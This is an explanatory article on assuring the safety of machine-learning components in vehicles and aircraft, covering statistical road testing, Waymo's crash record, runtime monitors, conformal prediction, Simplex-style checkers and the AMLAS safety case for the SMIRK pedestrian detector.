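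Finally, the system has to stay the same throughout the test, but developers of self-driving cars keep changing the software. Retraining after a failure usually helps, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can do unlimited harm. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free miles therefore restarts with each version.

Statistical models can estimate the trend across versions. Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied eight such models to records of the 528 times human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars during a 51-month period. The better models estimated a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. These estimates help a company plan its testing, but the models cannot detect that the latest update has made the car worse until the car fails again.

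### Choosing scenarios instead of waiting for them

A test car may drive for years before a child runs out from behind a bus in front of it. In scenario-based testing, engineers stage such events in a simulator or on a test track. They begin with a description in words, turn it into ranges for the child's speed, the car's speed and the lighting, and then choose exact values for each test. SMIRK's developers generated their 4,928 pedestrian scenarios in much the same way. Simulated failures hurt nobody, and a developer can repeat a scenario after every software change.

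*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that scenario-based testing lacks a statistical basis for safety claims. Developers have no principled rule for when to stop testing. They can report that they covered every combination of conditions on their list, but they cannot infer from this how often the car will crash. Coverage also depends on arbitrary choices, such as whether to divide speed into steps of 5 or 10 km/h.

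To calculate a crash rate from scenarios, engineers have to multiply the failure rate in each type of scenario by how often that type occurs on the road, then add up the results. Suppose a car hits the child in 1 of every 1,000 simulated runs, and drivers encounter this scenario once in 100,000 miles. The scenario then contributes one crash per 100 million miles. If it is in fact ten times as common, it contributes ten times as many crashes. The frequencies have to come from data about real roads, and the sum leaves out scenarios that nobody thought of.

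Staged scenarios can be slower than randomly chosen driving situations at finding faults. Suppose a team spreads 10,000 tests evenly over 100 types of scenario, 100 each. If a fault appears only in a type that makes up 0.01 percent of real driving, 10,000 random situations would include about one chance to find it, so staged tests are far better. But if that type makes up 20 percent of driving, random selection tests it about 2,000 times, compared with 100 for staging. The faults that random driving finds also tend to be the ones that would cause most crashes. The paper's mathematical model is simple, with a single fault that engineers always repair perfectly, but it is enough to refute the claim that one method is always better.

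A simulator must also resemble the road. The paper proposes comparing the two and works through an invented example:

- On the road, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios, or 3.4 percent.
- In the simulator, it has 45 in 2,000, or 2.25 percent.

The team wants 95 percent confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points but gets only 83 percent. After improving the simulator, it records 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and narrowly meets the 95 percent target. It then runs 50,000 more scenarios and estimates the simulated near-miss rate to be between 2.7 and 3.0 percent.

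That narrow range applies to the failure rate in the simulator. The real rate may still differ by two points or more, because the comparison uses only 500 road scenarios, and further simulation cannot reduce this uncertainty. Even if the two rates agree, the car could fail in different situations in the simulator and on the road. The comparison cannot be used for deaths, because 500 road scenarios will almost certainly include none. The researchers recognise this and would add evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics.

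Simulation is still useful because it is the only safe way to test many dangerous situations, and a crash in a realistic simulator is good evidence of a fault. But a safety case should not present a long list of passed scenarios as a failure rate.

### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, have now covered nearly the 275 million miles that RAND considered impractical for test cars. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. Waymo (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million three months earlier. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo has reported, a fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months.

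Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities. The human rate comes from police reports and estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts this rate because its taxis spend more time in some districts than in others. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. The intervals in the table reflect uncertainty in Waymo's crash count but not in the human rate, so they are somewhat too narrow.

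| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85 to 97% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |

These differences are large, and chance cannot explain them. They also vary by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 percent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 percent.

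Figures for single cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about two over that distance, and would have about a 15 percent chance of having none, by the zero-failure calculation.

The data are much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries, so at most three of the crashes it counts were fatal. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance. The count is therefore compatible both with no deaths and with a death rate close to the human average. Even if there were no deaths, the distance driven would be just short of the 275 million miles needed, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national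 rate is also a poor standard for taxis on city streets, because it includes rural roads and freeways.

Still, fatal crashes are mostly of the same kinds as crashes that cause serious injury, so a 95 percent reduction in the two combined is good indirect evidence of fewer deaths. This inference could fail if Waymo's rare serious crashes were deadlier than those of human drivers, or if an update gave every car in the fleet the same dangerous fault.

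### Criticisms of the comparison

Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The figures favour Waymo and come from the company itself. Waymo answers that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and that it publishes the report numbers so others can repeat the analysis. A journal published an earlier version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

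The count of serious crashes may be incomplete, because Waymo takes severity from police reports and leaves out a crash when it cannot obtain the report in time. The count is only three, so a few missing crashes would matter, but adding three more would still leave a reduction of 90 percent.

Another objection is that the human injury rate depends on an estimate of unreported crashes. Waymo raises the rate on the assumption that drivers don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. That is a national figure, and the true share may differ in Waymo's cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury and airbag crashes, which probably makes its reductions there look smaller than they are.

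Using an average driver as the standard is more debatable. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol plays a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat, and a fair one for deciding whether to replace a professional taxi driver. The average driver is a more suitable standard for estimating how many injuries the taxis prevent across a city, provided their passengers would otherwise have travelled with average drivers.

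The record supports Kalra and Paddock's statistics more than it contradicts them. They expected injury rates to be measurable within a few million miles and death rates to remain uncertain for far longer. They did not foresee a fleet large enough to collect the miles in a few years. But Waymo collected them on public roads, with paying passengers, after it had decided the cars were safe enough. The company calls the data retrospective and says it judges readiness by its safety case.

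The evidence also applies to a complete vehicle with all its sensors and safeguards, so it does not give a failure rate for the pedestrian detector alone. Another manufacturer could not install that detector in its own car and expect the same results. A record of this size would also not satisfy the stricter industrial or aviation targets. At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours. With no dangerous failures in that time, the record would support a claim of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is within SIL 2 but roughly 300 times the aviation target of 10⁻⁹.

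## Handling unfamiliar inputs with monitors and fallbacks

A failure rate measured in testing applies to inputs like those tested, but a system in daily use eventually receives different ones. Engineers can prepare for these with a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the ML component during operation and flags inputs or outputs the system should not rely on. When the monitor flags a problem, the system switches to a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as braking to a stop.

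### Why unfamiliar inputs cause failures

The simplest cause of distribution shift is a gap in the training data. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) trained an object detector on 70,000 driving photographs and tested it on others. It found 65 percent of the 24,650 people in the test and the same share of those in clear daytime scenes, but only 5 of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. With so few people, the true rate in those conditions could be from about 8 to 45 percent, which is still clearly below 65. The problem doesn't show in the overall figure, which would barely change if the detector had missed all 22.

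An unchanged detector can find a smaller share of people when a rare condition becomes common. About 1 in 1,100 people in the test appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. Based on the same numbers, the detector would find about 61 percent of people instead of 65 on a coast road where 1 in 10 appeared in those conditions.

Simulated training images differ from real ones in ways that are hard to list. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the runway in Google Earth images that imitate the view from a landing aircraft. They did not test it on real landing footage, because a model trained only on synthetic images would have needed adapting first, but they did add some of the flaws of real cameras to the synthetic images. The network was wrong on 20 percent of clean images and on 82 percent of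 images with strong random noise. Noise is only one difference between a synthetic image and a photograph, so these results are only a rough indication of the gap.

A network may also rely on a misleading correlation, like the classifier that recognised bears by the snow behind them. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, report that YOLOv8, a widely used detector, found 64 percent of the people in ordinary photographs but only 25 percent of those in sketches. A sketch keeps a person's outline but loses colour, shading and the texture of cloth, so the detector probably depends heavily on these features. However, artists also distort outlines, which may explain part of the drop.

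Finally, an attacker may alter the input on purpose, such as by changing pixels, as in the school bus photograph. According to the National Academies, putting stickers on real objects also fools vision systems. At the time of their report, the best networks correctly classified little more than 70 percent of altered images on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to such attacks. A low failure rate in ordinary driving doesn't protect against these attacks, because the attacker chooses the input.

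### Detecting novelty

A novelty detector measures how far a new input lies from the training data and raises an alarm when the distance is too great. The second network in SMIRK is a novelty detector.

Some methods use only the input. Dario and colleagues calculated the brightness, saturation, number of edges and variety of pixel values in each training image. Their monitor rejects a new image if it is extreme on any of these four measures. Other methods use the ML component itself. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers. A monitor can store these lists for the training images and measure how far a new image's list is from the nearest stored ones.

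These internal lists can omit features that make an input unfamiliar. The National Academies attribute this to networks being "lazy", meaning that a network learns to represent only what its training task required. Suppose a network describes lorries by width and height, because the lorries in its training data differed in no other way that mattered. A lorry then appears with steel pipes sticking out three metres behind. Its width and height are ordinary, so its distance to the nearest training example is close to zero. The monitor raises no alarm, and the car may plan to stop where the pipes are.

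Monitors that check only the input also miss some errors. When Dario and colleagues applied a medium-strength blur resembling frosted glass, the runway detector's error rate nearly doubled to 39 percent of images, and their monitor, which used image statistics, caught only about a sixth of those errors. It rejected every image with defocus blur of the same strength.

More varied training data makes blind spots rarer. To estimate how many remain, engineers can leave some known kinds of input, such as motorcycles, out of the training data and then check whether the monitor flags them. But this estimate is reliable only if future novel inputs resemble the ones left out, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check this before the system is in use. If engineers could identify the missing kinds of variation, they would collect examples of them, and those inputs would no longer be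 novel.

### Calibrated uncertainty and conformal prediction

A monitor can also use the component's own confidence if that confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. Uncorrected networks are often too confident when they are wrong. Engineers can correct this with a simple adjustment that needs few examples, but the examples must match the conditions after deployment.

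Conformal prediction turns such scores into a guarantee. Instead of one label, it gives a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. In its basic form it has three steps:

1. Collect n labelled images that the network has not trained on. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the right label.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and let q be the score at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
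3. For a new image x, include every label y that the network considers likely enough:

C(x) = {y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q}

The set C(x) then contains the right label with a probability of at least 1 − α. This is because, if the new image comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the n + 1 possible positions among their scores. The chance that it falls at position k or lower is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

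With 999 images and α = 1 percent, q is the 990th score. Suppose it is 0.95, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 5 percent. For a clear image, the network might give "pedestrian" 97 percent, and the set contains only that label. For an image at dusk, it might give "litter bin" 65 percent, "pedestrian" 32 percent and "cyclist" 3 percent. The set then contains "litter bin" and "pedestrian", and a car programmed to be cautious slows down, although "litter bin" is the most likely label.

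The proof assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. This is true when all the images are drawn at random from one pool. If the engineers calibrated with images taken in sunshine and the new image is taken in fog, the assumption fails, so the guarantee is lost in exactly the situation where an unfamiliar-input monitor has to work.

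Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all images. If 1 percent of them show dusk, the set could be wrong at dusk every time and still be right 99 percent of the time overall. Very small error rates also require enormous calibration sets. For α = 10⁻⁹, n must be about a billion, because with fewer images k is larger than n and the only valid set is the list of all labels. Testers face much the same obstacle when they try to show a tiny failure rate.

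The rest of the system can still use the sets to decide when to be careful. According to Frueh's *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an article on the National Academies study, a car should slow down and take more pictures when its uncertainty is high. For some predictions, the system can also recalibrate during operation. The National Academies point out that a car learns within seconds whether it correctly predicted the movements of other road users.

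### How well monitors work on real detectors

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic runway images. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the operational design domain. The second is the monitor based on image statistics. The third records the range of the network's internal values during correct detections and rejects anything outside it. The table gives shares of all images:

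| Monitor | Wrong results let through | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and angle | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image statistics | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors catch about half of the errors, and each one catches some that the others miss. But they also reject so many good results that only 59 percent of images get through, and nearly 18 percent of those are still wrong. A result that passes all three monitors is therefore only slightly more likely to be correct than one from a system with no monitor. The test was strict, since it counted a runway box as wrong if it was somewhat out of place. The researchers consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

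Part of the difficulty is that a detector can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and still miss people in ordinary photographs, often just because they are small or half hidden. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how often a monitor gives a higher alarm score to an image with a missed person than to an image where the detector found everyone. Three novelty detectors achieved between 52.5 and 54.3 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

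The researchers then trained a monitor on examples of the detector's actual failures. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats disagreement as a warning. It scored 92.9 percent. The researchers set its threshold to reject 5 percent of the images in which the detector had found everyone. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people, up from 64.3 percent without a monitor.

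Predicting failure directly is clearly the better idea, though it had an advantage in the comparison because the novelty detectors had no examples of failures to learn from. A simpler monitor that had such examples reached 69.1 percent. The improvement is also smaller on unfamiliar images. Across six collections that included paintings, cartoons and bad weather, the new monitor raised the share of people found only from 29.1 to 34.2 percent. The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for unfamiliar images as well, which its own results contradict. Running DINO beside the detector also takes time, and the researchers have not measured how much.

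Developers can easily overrate a monitor based on a small trial. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pilot study that would have overstated a new method's gain about tenfold compared with the full experiment.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

A monitor needs to be extremely accurate before its alarms are useful. Suppose a car meets a dangerous unfamiliar input once per 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses 5 percent of such inputs. One dangerous input then goes undetected every 20,000 hours. Suppose the monitor also raises a false alarm on one frame in 10,000. At ten frames a second, the car intervenes needlessly about every 17 minutes. Over 1,000 hours, the monitor raises 3,600 false alarms and at most one real one.

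Engineers can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the monitor then misses more. The next table shows the trade for a monitor whose scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for familiar and one for dangerous inputs, placed so that they reproduce the figures above:

| Dangerous inputs missed | One gets through every | One false alarm every |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 hours | 84 seconds |
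| 5% | 20,000 hours | 17 minutes |
| 20% | 5,000 hours | 9 hours |
| 50% | 2,000 hours | 680 hours |

None of these settings is good. If every dangerous input the monitor misses causes a dangerous failure, even the top row barely reaches SIL 1, and drivers would not keep a car that braked unnecessarily every minute and a half. Yet this hypothetical monitor is far better than real ones. It would score above 99.99 percent on the comparison in which Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor scored 92.9 percent. At ten frames a second, their 5 percent false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm every two seconds.

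A system can wait for three alarms in a row before it acts. This removes most false alarms that last a single frame, but not those with a lasting cause, and at 70 km/h the car travels another four metres while the system waits. Making the response milder is often better. Many more false alarms are acceptable if the car eases off the accelerator than if it brakes at full force, although easing off also gives less protection when the alarm is real.

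### Building a checker around the component

Engineers often have more success with a checker that doesn't judge the ML component. The Simplex architecture, designed for trying out new controllers safely, has three parts, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains. A high-performance controller, here the learned one, normally runs the system. A simple safe controller can take over, and a monitor selects which of them is in control. Engineers verify the safe controller and the monitor by conventional means. The safe controller doesn't have to do everything the learned one can, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental. For example, a controller that can only stop a car is much easier to verify than one that can drive it through a city.

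*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in a driving simulator. Its checker finds obstacles with lidar and geometry, without ML. The checker is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if it is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. More distant obstacles therefore have to be taller for detection to be certain. Engineers can use this rule to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

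To imitate a missed detection, the researchers recorded the learned driver on an empty road and replayed its actions with an obstacle present. They ran each case ten times:

| System | Obstacle in the lane: crashes | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 10 |
| With the checker | 0 | 1 |
| With a checker that knows the lanes | 0 | 7 |

The plain checker prevents every crash, but it also stops the car for obstacles that are not in the way. The version in the last row gets the lane positions from the learned driver and brakes hard only for obstacles in the car's lane. For obstacles in the next lane, it just releases the accelerator.

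Safety standards normally forbid a verified checker to use unverified ML outputs. Bansal and colleagues make an exception for lane detection, arguing that this is sound because lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection. But a single network produces both outputs from the same sensors, and fog could spoil both at once, which weakens the argument. If the network then places an obstacle in the wrong lane, the car coasts towards it, whereas a checker that did not use lane detection would have braked. Bansal and colleagues assume correct lane detection and accept a small loss of robustness in return for fewer needless stops. Their guarantee also requires working sensors and obstacles that stand still or move away, so it does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road.

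Diverse channels can also catch missed detections. Two copies of one network make the same mistakes, so the second channel should use a different sensor and a different method. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, and the car brakes when either reports one. If their misses are unrelated, both channels miss only 1 obstacle in a million. If heavy rain causes 1 percent of each channel's misses, and always makes both miss the same obstacles, they both miss about 1 in 90,000. The car also brakes for either channel's false alarms. SMIRK's two sensors don't provide this protection because it brakes only when both agree.

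Engineers can also filter the outputs, passing on safe commands and changing unsafe ones just enough to make them safe. *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2024) tested such a filter on a learned controller for a robot arm. Without the filter, the arm always reached its target but hit something in 32 percent of runs, even in the easiest setting. With it, there were no collisions in any setting, and the arm still reached its target in 83 to 100 percent of runs. A filter can only prevent collisions with obstacles that are in its input data, so it cannot protect a worker's hand that the perception system fails to detect.

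Industrial firms are trying similar designs. *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes safeguards that Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, developed for Hitachi to surround a learned planner for a robot arm that shares its workspace with a person. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, every safeguard made the robot safer and all of them together worked best, though they sometimes intervened when the planner would have been safe without them. The institute calls the lost productivity acceptable but publishes no percentages, so outsiders cannot judge the trade-off.

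### When stopping is not safe

A robot arm can usually stop as its fallback, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback has to be another manoeuvre, and the system must switch to it while that manoeuvre is still possible.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a filter that always keeps an escape route open. The filter calculates the path the aircraft would take if a backup controller took over. It then limits the main controller's commands so that this path stays clear and ends in a state the aircraft can safely maintain, such as a level circle. In simulation, a neural network flew the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, towards another aircraft, and the filter had to make it turn away. The guarantee of an escape route depends on an accurate model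 of how the aircraft flies and on knowing where the other aircraft is.

A filter of this kind has since flown on the real X-62. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that it completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. The flights are evidence that the filter works on a fast jet. However, a human pilot gave the commands, so the flights did not test the filter with a learned controller, which might fail in ways a test pilot would not think of.

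Designers of aircraft safeguards also worry about false alarms. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes a system without ML that pulls fighter aircraft up before they hit the ground. It acts only after a human pilot would have reacted, when the danger is almost certainly real, so it rarely disturbs a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Waiting this long is possible because the aircraft can pull up very hard. A safeguard on an airliner or a heavy lorry has to act earlier, when the danger is less certain, and will therefore raise more false alarms.

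### What a human supervisor can do in a few seconds

Many safety arguments rely on a person to take over when the ML component fails. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines a plan for a flight test in which a neural network would steer one aircraft into formation with another. An expert safety pilot with only one thing to watch for monitors the whole test, ready to take control. The engineers allow for the pilot's reaction time, and the plan keeps the aircraft far enough apart for the pilot to recover if the network breaks a limit.

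SMIRK's driver is in a much worse position. The system checks whether to brake when the car is four seconds from a collision, which at 70 km/h is 78 metres away. Full braking on a dry road takes about 24 metres, so braking must start within 2.8 seconds. If the monitor takes one second to flag the detector's output as unreliable, the driver has 1.8 seconds left. A driver who is already watching the pedestrian can probably brake in that time, but one who is reading a phone must first look up, find the pedestrian, realise that the car is not going to brake and move a foot to the pedal.

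False alarms make this worse because people learn to disregard the warning. At one false alarm every 17 minutes, a driver would typically hear thousands before the first real alarm, and would sensibly look for a reason before braking. A safety case that counts the driver as a safeguard should therefore include ordinary drivers' reaction times, measured after weeks of use at the finished product's false-alarm rate. People are more useful when the fallback has already slowed or stopped the vehicle and they have a minute to decide whether the shape in the road is a person or a bin bag.

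## Fitting machine learning into existing safety processes

ML developers and safety engineers both need to work on a detector with its monitors and fallback, but their working habits conflict. ML developers train a model, study its mistakes, change the data and train again, sometimes several times a day. Safety engineers work in stages, and at the end of each stage somebody signs a document that the next stage relies on.

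### Where the two teams clash

Most evidence on these conflicts comes from small interview studies. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people, mainly from car and telecommunications companies, including developers, a requirements engineer and a functional safety manager. For *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*, Wu (2023) interviewed 11 software developers and ML scientists at nine companies, but no safety engineers.

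Developers can't complete the data requirements at the start because they find out which data a model needs by training it and looking at the results. Heyn and colleagues found that developers often choose data by undocumented habits. One function developer mentioned a requirement to collect data in varying weather and asked, "What does that mean?" Safety tests can also take longer than retraining. If a team retrains every week and the full tests take a month, the results always describe a model that the developers have already replaced.

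Wu concluded that the V-model could help with several problems interviewees had met, such as confusion over who tests the whole system, but that it takes extra effort. Both points are opinions from a discussion, since the study did not try the V-model on a project.

The teams also judge new versions by different standards. An ML engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that a regression is acceptable if "an improvement somewhere else" justifies it. A solution architect in the same study said that to estimate accuracy, "you take the worst scenario". Suppose a retrained detector misses 1,000 fewer adults and 50 more children. Its average performance has improved, but a safety engineer would want to know why it now misses those children. The teams can avoid much of this argument by agreeing before training on the groups of people for whom detection must not get worse.

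A less visible problem is that ML teams often test every version of a model on the same images from a shared collection, which can make the version they choose look safer than it is. Suppose 20 versions of a detector each miss 5 percent of pedestrians overall, and the team tests them all on the same 1,000 images. If their misses are unrelated, the luckiest version will miss only about 3.7 percent in the test, and the team will choose that one and report its score. Safety engineers therefore want separate people to run the final test on images that the developers have never used.

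Five of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees said that the safety standards at their companies give no suitable guidance on ML. Companies often respond by assigning the whole safety function to a conventional monitor instead of the ML model. A function developer objected that safety should come from "the combination of the two". The objection is fair when the monitor depends on the model's output, as it does in SMIRK, but weaker when the monitor can detect the danger by itself. The safety manager pointed out that even then, engineers have to prove that a fault in the model cannot corrupt the monitor's memory or messages.

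### The W-shaped life cycle

The V-model has no step for training. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how EASA's guidance and a draft aviation standard, ED-324, add a second V for it, which turns the drawing into a W. The work then goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the ML component from those for the system.
2. They specify the data, collect them and divide them into sets for training, tuning and testing.
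3. Developers train models, compare them and return for more data when necessary.
4. The team verifies the chosen model on the test data. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. Software engineers convert the model for the aircraft's computer, and the team checks that it performs as well there as it did after training.
6. The team integrates the component and tests the complete system.

Developers can repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as they like, and only the final version needs a signature. After step 4, the trained model serves as the specification for ordinary software work, so safety engineers have a fixed reference to check against. The makers of the helicopter weight estimator did this when they compared its outputs on the avionics processor with those of the trained model. Engineers have to examine the software and hardware together to complete the check, because the converted model's accuracy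 depends on how the two interact.

The W-shaped process specifies when to verify, but not how much evidence is enough. EASA asks for measurable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, researchers were still investigating practical ways to demonstrate those limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on the development process and gives too little attention to the finished model. The agency wants direct evidence about the deployed model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. This is reasonable because a team can follow every step of the process and still produce a poor detector.

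### AMLAS and the SMIRK safety case

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method the University of York published in 2021, gives more detail on what the evidence should be. Each of its six stages ends with a written argument. A diagram shows the main claim at the top and splits it into smaller claims until each one rests on a document, a data set or a test result. Borg and colleagues followed all six stages for SMIRK.

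In the scoping stage, engineers decide what the ML component is responsible for. SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and the team made the component responsible both for braking in that case and for not braking otherwise. AMLAS assumes the earlier hazard analysis is correct, so it does not catch hazards that the analysis missed.

In the requirements stage, the team turned this into numerical targets. For example, the component has to find 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres and locate them to within 50 centimetres. The 93 percent comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. The team confirmed by testing that SMIRK could reach it, but nobody derived it from an acceptable number of deaths, as Pai did for the taxiing aircraft. The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, not people lying in the road. Reviewers from the partner organisations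 read the document separately and then met to compare notes. They added two requirements, that SMIRK should recognise people of any size and that it should recognise people of any appearance.

In the data stage, the team checks whether the images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Under one accuracy rule, the box around a pedestrian can be at most 10 percent larger than necessary. For balance, the team roughly matched the mix of pedestrians killed in Sweden, but included a higher share of women. Children make up 12.5 percent of the pedestrians in the images, close to their 12 percent share of deaths but less than half their 27 percent share of accidents.

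In the learning stage, the developers trained the detector and tested it on 139,526 images. It falsely detected pedestrians within 80 metres in 0.42 percent of images, four times the limit, often because it classified cones as people. The second network, which rejects unfamiliar objects, cut the rate to 0.012 percent.

For the verification stage, engineers from another company used 208,884 new images:

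| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK did not meet the requirement in the bottom row, although the engineers concluded that it met every requirement. The written requirement allows 1 percent of sequences to fail, but the limit used in the results table is 3 percent.

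The second network also brings back some of the danger that the detector had removed, raising the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Nearly 2,600 of these misses are of one figure, the construction worker. All the figures went through the same scenarios, so SMIRK misses him in roughly 8.5 percent of his images at that range, above the 7 percent limit. The second network probably rejects him because nobody in the training images wore clothes like his. Borg and colleagues did examine children separately, since SMIRK misses them most often over all distances, and found a miss rate of only 0.81 percent within 50 metres.

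The consequences could be worse than one would expect from the 8.5 percent figure, because once the second network rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as unfamiliar for the rest of the encounter. If the network rejects the construction worker before the car starts to brake, later images cannot correct the mistake.

The deployment stage tests the whole system in simulated drives. The team reduced 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position and speed to 25 scenarios in which every pair of values appears at least once, then ran each again with small random changes. SMIRK braked in all 50 runs, including those with the construction worker. In two of the original 25, the car still hit the pedestrian, who had started no more than 20 metres away, and in one of these it was travelling at 16 metres per second and barely slowed. With no failures to brake in 50 runs, the zero-failure formula gives only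 an upper limit of about 6 percent on how often SMIRK fails to brake in such scenarios, and it assumes the team had drawn them at random.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge many other gaps. With the second network on, SMIRK finds only 78 percent of people who are partly outside the picture. That network is so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for anything nearer than 10 metres. The simulated road contained only what the team had placed there, so the detector encountered few objects other than pedestrians. Every pedestrian also had the same radar signature.

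One gap is in the record of who did what. The team removed most of it because the partner companies were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. This is tolerable for a research demonstration, but an assessor of a real car would need to know who checked each result and whether the checkers were independent.

### Confirmation bias

Safety researcher Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and give less attention to evidence that it isn't. The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod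 was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

Defenders reply that people would bring the same bias to any other form of evidence, and that a safety case at least lets others see and challenge the reasoning. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and to call them risk cases so that writers would concentrate on what could go wrong. Other supporters want writers to list reasons each claim might be false and answer every one before an assessor accepts the claim. This is close to Leveson's own remedy of searching for ways the system could be unsafe.

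SMIRK gives some support to both sides. Its developers published enough detail for a reader to find the construction worker. Independent engineers had the same figures but passed the system because they checked the average against the limit. Independent testing helps less when testers follow the developers' list of questions than when they are free to look for problems.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. There is no fixed set of labelled images to check, so the data stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan to find out when the model fails, and the developers don't see the plan.

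Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its destination before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in risky zones. The verification team tested it from random starting points and then from points close to the obstacle:

| Measure | Limit | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
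| Average time in risky zones | 20 steps | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

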